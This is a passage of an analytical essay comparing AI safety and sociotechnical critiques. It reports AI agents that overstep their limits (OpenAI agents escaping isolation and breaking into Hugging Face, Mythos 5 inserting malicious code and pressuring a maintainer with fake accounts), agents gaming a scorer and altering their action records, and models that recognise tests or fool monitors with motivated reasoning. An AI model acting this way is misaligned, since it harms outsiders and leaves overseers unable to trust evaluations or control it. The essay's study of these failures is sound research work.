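Other AI safety researchers looked beyond AI systems themselves to the incentives of the people who build and use them. Analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, in which somebody intends harm, and accidents, in which a system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that some dangers, such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. They proposed a structural perspective, in which analysts examine how a technology changes the choices people face. The technology might, for example, create new trade-offs between safety and performance, or make competition seem winner-take-all.

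These questions would also have been useful at Uber, where pressure to please passengers may have led managers to remove emergency braking. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe had accepted an important part of the critics' third argument before Dobbe wrote his handbook chapter. But they worried about relations between rival states, while the critics were more concerned with the power of companies and governments over ordinary people.

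*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, sorts problems partly by whether one person or many people delegate tasks to one AI system or several. They observed that existential safety involves so many present and future stakeholders that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher. They also hoped that present-day problems in safety and ethics would lead to collaboration. But their subject was human survival, and they acknowledged neglecting many other safety and social issues.

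In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) called AI safety "not purely a technical problem". Keeping a person in the loop can be expensive. A company that reduces the risk of extinction pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit, so it has too little incentive to invest. A better alignment method might make safety cheaper, but it would not remove this problem.

Krueger also started an argument within AI safety about the word "accident". In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took Krueger to mean that a disaster caused by negligence is not an accident. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural", by contrast, suggested that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

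Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika drew on the same engineering tradition as the critics. Their *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) reviewed ideas from hazard analysis and system safety and applied them to existential risk. They accepted that safety depends on organisations as well as models, but they kept existential risk as their subject and urged researchers to favour work that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

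Engineers' methods also have limits that matter to both communities. When Rismani presented STPA at the Stanford workshop, participants asked whether it could handle deliberate harm. Rismani answered that security methods usually suit such cases better, although STPA can treat some of them as failures of control. STPA also assumes that analysts have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about.

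### AI agents at a fairness conference

In June 2023 a group of 22 researchers brought one of AI safety's main topics to FAccT. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, included Krueger, from AI safety, and Rismani, from the research on hazard analysis. They did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. In their account, a system has more agency if it

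- can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so,
- affects the world without a person in between,
- behaves as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective, and
- makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

With a search engine, for example, the user chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the literature review. A system that produces the whole review on request has more agency, and its user may no longer decide which papers are relevant.

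Some scholars object that calling software an agent hides the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues agreed that people remain responsible, but thought this was compatible with machine agency, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They considered it riskier to deny machine agency, because people who do so will not recognise when they are giving up their own. Citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they also attributed responsibility to economic incentives and company culture as well as to individual developers.

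They expected kinds of harm that fairness researchers already studied. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worried that recommendation systems that learn to maximise engagement over months have an incentive to change what their users want. In that example, the fault lies partly in the objective, as Amodei and colleagues would have expected, but the company chose the objective and profits from the result.

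Chan and colleagues also answered the argument that much deployed AI does not work. They agreed that failures ought to discourage companies from releasing more autonomous systems, but expected hype and investment to outweigh this. Companies might therefore release agents even if they were unreliable, so people had reason to prepare for agents even if they doubted the publicity. They responded to the charge that such preparation makes the technology seem inevitable by arguing that researchers can campaign for a ban and still study how to reduce harm if the campaign fails.

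This paper is the clearest example of the two approaches working together, but it is mostly about harms that future systems might cause and does not show which controls would prevent them.

### The quarrel of 2023

As this work appeared, members of the two communities publicly attacked each other's priorities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who replied at the end of the month. They accused the letter of focusing on imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. They agreed with some of its proposals, including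 ways to identify synthetic media, but thought its fearmongering overshadowed them.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics of those companies were suspicious of the executives' signatures because the executives were selling the technology they warned about.

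Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took a different approach in their July article in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted more research on AI's risks within the social systems around it. They wanted to broaden AI safety, not replace it. At the Stanford workshop, which he helped organise, Lazar argued that normative goals such as safety require both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

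Others distrusted the term "AI safety". On 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said that governments should address the full range of AI's risks, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded the attention to current harms, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that the speech still centred policy on "safe AI". Chen was the policy director of Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology.

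The two sides proposed more similar policies than their rhetoric suggested. *FLI report policymaking in the pause* lists seven recommendations from the Future of Life Institute, only one of which is for more technical safety research. The others include independent audits, national AI agencies and liability for harm caused by AI. A liability law could help the people whom Michigan's software falsely flagged for fraud as well as the victims of a future disaster.

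### Priorities, power and causes

Much of the quarrel was about priorities and practicality rather than what causes accidents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two complaints that keep the communities apart. One is that the focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. The other, from engineers, is that calls for justice and inclusion are often too vague to build into software.

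The complaint about distraction depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and whether work on it displaces other work. An accident report can't settle these questions. A researcher who puts extinction first and one who puts police surveillance first could both accept the NTSB's findings about the crash in Tempe and agree that organisations cause accidents. Krueger's belief that companies underinvest in safety was a reason to worry more about extinction.

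The engineers' complaint that the critics' remedies are too vague applies to some proposals, particularly those that ask for inclusion without saying whose objection should win. It applies less to system safety, because a rule that no car may be tested without a second employee is specific, even though it constrains a company instead of a model.

Who has the power to define safety is a political question, and people can disagree about it even if no accident ever happens. But the distribution of power can also cause accidents. Macrae found that staff at Uber could not halt testing when they had a safety concern. AI safety researchers who want to prevent accidents therefore have a reason to study authority inside companies, even if they don't share the critics' wider politics.

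### How separate are the communities?

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, opened the Stanford workshop by describing how the AI safety community maintains itself. Ahmed described close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Members meet and find career advice online, forecast the progress of AI, publish research and offer large prizes. The forecasts help recruit researchers, because the field depends on the belief that much more capable AI is coming. The Alignment Forum, a website that accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, serves as a kind of journal.

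Valenzuela and Harding warn that a community this homogeneous may exclude outsiders, although Ahmed also thought fairness researchers could learn from its organising. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses work by Ahmed and colleagues to trace the culture of AI safety back to cybernetics and transhumanism. Dobbe and colleagues also took their idea of feedback from cybernetics, so the two communities share some intellectual origins.

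Research on AI safety extends well beyond this community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases in November 2023 for papers on AI with words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after screening. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers on superintelligent machines. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

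The method partly explains these results. A search for "robust" will find papers on noisy data by people who may not consider themselves AI safety researchers, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that stated a clear need for safe AI. They left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. They also excluded papers about a single application that offered no broader lesson, which could have removed the kind of case studies the critics used.

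The review shows that AI safety covers more than extinction, but it also partly supports the critics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare the work on robustness and accuracy to reliability engineering, which Leveson distinguishes from safety. Most of the common topics concern the behaviour of a model or its data. A field can therefore focus much less on extinction than its critics suppose and still pay too little attention to institutions.

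Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed a paper or author as mixed if the keywords came from both fields.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

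Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same community. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the safety-only and ethics-only authors had chosen one another at random, so the separation is substantial. But the calculation appears to exclude any mixed group. They give in-group rates of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. If there are only two groups, those rates imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. That makes 491 out of 591, which matches the reported 83.1 per cent.

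The headline figure therefore gives little information about the 51 per cent of repeat authors who had published on both subjects. That percentage may be too high, because a single keyword could be enough to classify a safety specialist as "mixed". Co-authorship also does not capture other kinds of influence. For instance, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite Dobbe, Raji and Rismani without having written with them.

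Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. They have stronger evidence that the two fields are farther apart than chance would predict. Through chains of up to five co-authorships, 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

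Some researchers now deliberately work across the boundary. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* with Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes removing the boundary by treating every effort to prevent harm from AI as part of the field, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and judging each on its merits. Funders who adopted that definition would still have to compare a small chance of extinction with near-certain harm to a few thousand families.

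## Do the critiques hold for capable AI agents that act on their own?

The critics built their case on test cars, benefit scores and police forecasts. These systems did harm when they failed at a task or when officials acted on their output, but none of them searched for ways around the limits people had set, as some AI agents now do. A developer or customer gives an agent a goal, and the agent plans its own steps, writes and runs software, and may work for days without supervision. If it pursues a goal its makers did not choose, part of the hazard comes from the model, and better management and regulation alone cannot remove that part.

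This objection is about the limits of safety constraints. A hospital can rely on different connectors to keep medicine and oxygen tubes from being mixed up, because tubes don't act on their own. A constraint on a capable agent works only if the agent cannot get around it or does not try. Whether it tries depends partly on its training, which is the subject of agent-centric AI safety. Leveson's theory allows for people who depart from procedures, but it attributes their behaviour to their surroundings and recommends changing those. Changing an AI agent's surroundings may not be enough to stop it from getting around a constraint.

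### How the critics restated their case

Dobbe wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* in response to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025. The experts had found that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe replied that such methods address a model's reliability, not the safety of the system that uses it. Pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. But a highly accurate face recognition system can do grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

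Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers work out what a component must do from the system it will join, but a general-purpose model can join almost any system. When problems appear, its developers tend to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Dobbe often prefers simpler models where safety is critical. The argument shows that nobody can certify a model in advance as safe for every use, but a developer may still be able to make one model much less dangerous than another in a given use.

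Joshua Kroll and three colleagues went further in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They class alignment, robustness and benchmark scores as properties of components. These properties are necessary for safety but do not establish it. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", especially when such questions draw attention away from how components interact in real systems. In their view, catastrophes such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger usually involve risks that people knew about and did not act on.

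If the critics are right, investigators of an accident involving agents should find weak controls and missed warnings. If the objection is right, some models should behave much worse than others under the same conditions, and fixing the conditions should not always fix the behaviour. Two events in July 2026 provide evidence on both views.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found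 a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible by mistake. Within hours, they found a way to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

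The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR identified 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. They expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest. OpenAI had not asked for any of this cooperation, so it is good evidence for the objection.

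It is also a large-scale case of reward hacking, a problem Raji and Dobbe left out when they compared the 2016 agenda with real accidents. Amodei and colleagues had expected reward hacking to become more serious as systems became more autonomous, which is what happened at OpenAI.

The critics can also point to OpenAI's failures. The isolation did not work, and some of the exercises were defective. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know the attack was happening. According to METR, OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on 26 June. Whatever the company knew about these earlier incidents at the time, the July tests still went ahead.

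According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Rules that apply only when a company puts a product on the market would not have covered it.

The agents' behavior also supports the critics' claim that safety is an emergent property. METR judged that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some passed on information, others assigned work, and others tested ideas to their own detriment. An evaluator who had tested one agent at a time could have missed the danger. The interactions that mattered here were among agents, while the critics had mostly written about interactions between software and people.

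METR could say much less about why OpenAI's controls had failed. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the agreed questions excluded how well its safeguards worked and how it planned to improve them. Investigators could not run the main model themselves, though OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data on request. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the agents, and OpenAI itself supplied most of the information about its own role. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's supervision and risk management as well as its software.

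### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. In a security exercise, it asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, and no harm resulted.

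To find out what the models could do, the institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

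The conditions do not explain why the models behaved so differently. Anthropic counts unsanctioned action by Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If those 43 runs are among the institute's 122, the other models together took such action in one of the remaining 79, or about 1 per cent.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up, compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a security exercise with a specified target but could attack outsiders instead.

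| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models attacked much less often after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more often with each new version, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The scenarios were the same for all of them, which suggests that changes in the models caused both trends.

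### A false picture or a bad decision?

When an operator makes a mistake, Leveson would ask what the operator had been told. In September 2026 Anthropic described four other incidents in which the answer explains much of what happened. An evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In system safety's terms, the people running the test had given the agents a wrong process model.

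Järviniemi and colleagues in effect tested whether a better process model would have stopped Mythos 5. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

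After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

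This is hard to explain by the operator's surroundings alone. The nurse in Leveson's example would presumably have given the drug if someone had told her the new operation required it, whereas Mythos 5 could state the relevant facts correctly and still act against them. The explicit instruction helped a great deal, which supports Dobbe's advice to write constraints down, but the result also shows how much weaker an instruction is than a physical barrier. The experiment is limited because operators would usually put such an instruction in the original task, not in a summary.

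The researchers also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. In one, a model inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, though they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm this.

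If they are right, a fault in the model began with a company's decisions about what to reward, perhaps under pressure to sell agents that finish their work. That would fit the critics' argument about institutions. But to correct the fault, the company would still need a training method that works in long tasks as well as for direct questions, and hiring a new safety manager would not provide one.

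### Where was the hazard?

This paragraph's argument is an inference from the investigators' findings, and none of them made it themselves. In the institute's test, removing internet access or using a different model would probably have prevented the attack. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access, and other models with the same access almost always left outsiders alone. The hazard was the combination of a model disposed to exceed its task and a connection that let it do so. System safety defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, so its vocabulary fits this case well.

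Asking about risk "from AI" is therefore useful if the question is specific. The institute asked why Mythos 5 behaved as it did and found large differences between models that an analysis of the institute's own procedures could not have revealed. Kroll and colleagues are right that a low attack rate would not make a system safe, but that is no reason for researchers to stop asking what a model contributes to the risk.

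UK AISI could remove the hazard by changing its own set-up. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and treats the failure of alignment as an additional cause. This is almost entirely the critics' position. Dobbe's preference for simpler models would have been less useful, since the institute's job is to test general-purpose models.

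Isolating an agent sacrifices much more of its usefulness outside a laboratory. A customer who wants an agent to maintain software must give it access to real projects and people. Anthropic (2026) mentions an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. Its owner could have cut it off from the internet, but then it could not have contributed to the project. When an agent needs more access to be useful, its safety depends more on how it uses that access.

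Dobbe's comparison with weather forecasts fails at the same point. Pilots can safely use an unreliable forecast because they have other instruments and because checking a forecast does not change it. People who supervise agents may have neither advantage.

### When the model recognises the test

In Dobbe's process model, every controller needs to observe the state of what it controls. A developer or regulator deciding whether to allow an agent gets much of this information from tests, and an agent that detects a test can make the results misleading by behaving differently.

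Suppose a model recognises a share *p* of its tests. It attacks at rate *a* when it recognises a test and at rate *b* when it does not. The attack rate that testers measure is

*m* = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

What matters in use is closer to *b*, if the model does not suspect a test there. With invented figures, two very different models can get the same result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
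| Share of tests it recognises | 98% | None |
| Attack rate when it recognises a test | 0% | Not applicable |
| Attack rate when it does not | 60% | 1.2% |
| Measured attack rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Repeating the test would give a more precise value of *m* but would not distinguish the models. This is why Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the fall in attacks after Mythos 5 to better alignment. Mythos 5's output mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the output of Anthropic's later models did so much more often.

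They also could not measure *p* well. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, it called it an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, far more often than it had mentioned the idea while working. A model's written reasoning may leave out a thought that affects its behaviour, and a direct question may prompt an idea that had no effect on it.

The test can also overstate how often a model would attack in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might attack less if it believed that real people were involved, so its 32 per cent attack rate could be too high. The researchers still recommend counting such attacks as important evidence, because some models also claim to be in a simulation when they are in real use.

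Dobbe had warned that people behave differently when they expect an audit. An organisation can address this by observing ordinary work, and developers do monitor agents in use. But many of these monitors read the agent's own reasoning and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own incidents. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the record afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

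About 7 per cent of the OpenAI agents in METR's data altered parts of the record of their actions, usually in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the changes were aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but people had to rely on the same records. The records were also so long that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. It mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that OpenAI had been testing.

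The Dutch tax office had likewise given its regulator false information, but investigators could respond by demanding documents and questioning officials. Regulators should be able to demand an AI company's records too, but even complete records will not show whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Investigators would need ways to detect what a model has recognised without relying on its own account, or training that makes it behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it. System-safety analysis identifies the missing feedback, but supplying it may require research on models.

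### Was the fear of losing control premature?

In 2022, Raji and colleagues argued that fears of misaligned machines assumed AI did what its developers asked, when much of it did not. Capable agents have made that view of what AI can do outdated. Hundreds of them coordinated an attack on a technology company over several days. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), for a September 2026 hearing on attacks by AI agents, describes the break-in and wider patterns across the industry.

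The inference was also mistaken, because fear of losing control does not presume that developers can make a system do whatever they say. A developer can lose control of an agent because it is good at hacking but does not reliably respect limits. The problem in both cases was that OpenAI and the institute could not get their agents to keep to their assigned tasks.

Raji and colleagues' warning that people should check whether AI products work still holds. At OpenAI, defective exercises gave agents a reason to cheat, and the agents then misjudged how the company would score them. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, despite their efforts. Ordinary faults in a test had helped cause the kind of event that Raji and colleagues considered a distraction from such faults. Checking the exercises before running them would have removed one of the causes, whatever the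 company believed about superintelligence.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case for safety

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both approaches. It defends eight main claims about the risk that Anthropic's models might act against human interests in high-stakes settings. Several are about the models themselves, for example that they are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Others are that the company's monitoring, isolation and other controls would probably limit any harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

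In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

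The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A system safety engineer would still object to a control structure in which the company supplies all the evidence and can block the reviewer from publishing. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future reviews after Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

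Their main conclusion should worry both communities, because neither the critics nor alignment researchers provided the protection that comes from limited capability, and it will weaken as models improve. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the UK institute's simulations. When it held back, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles rather than the wrongness of an attack, and a more capable model would face fewer such obstacles.
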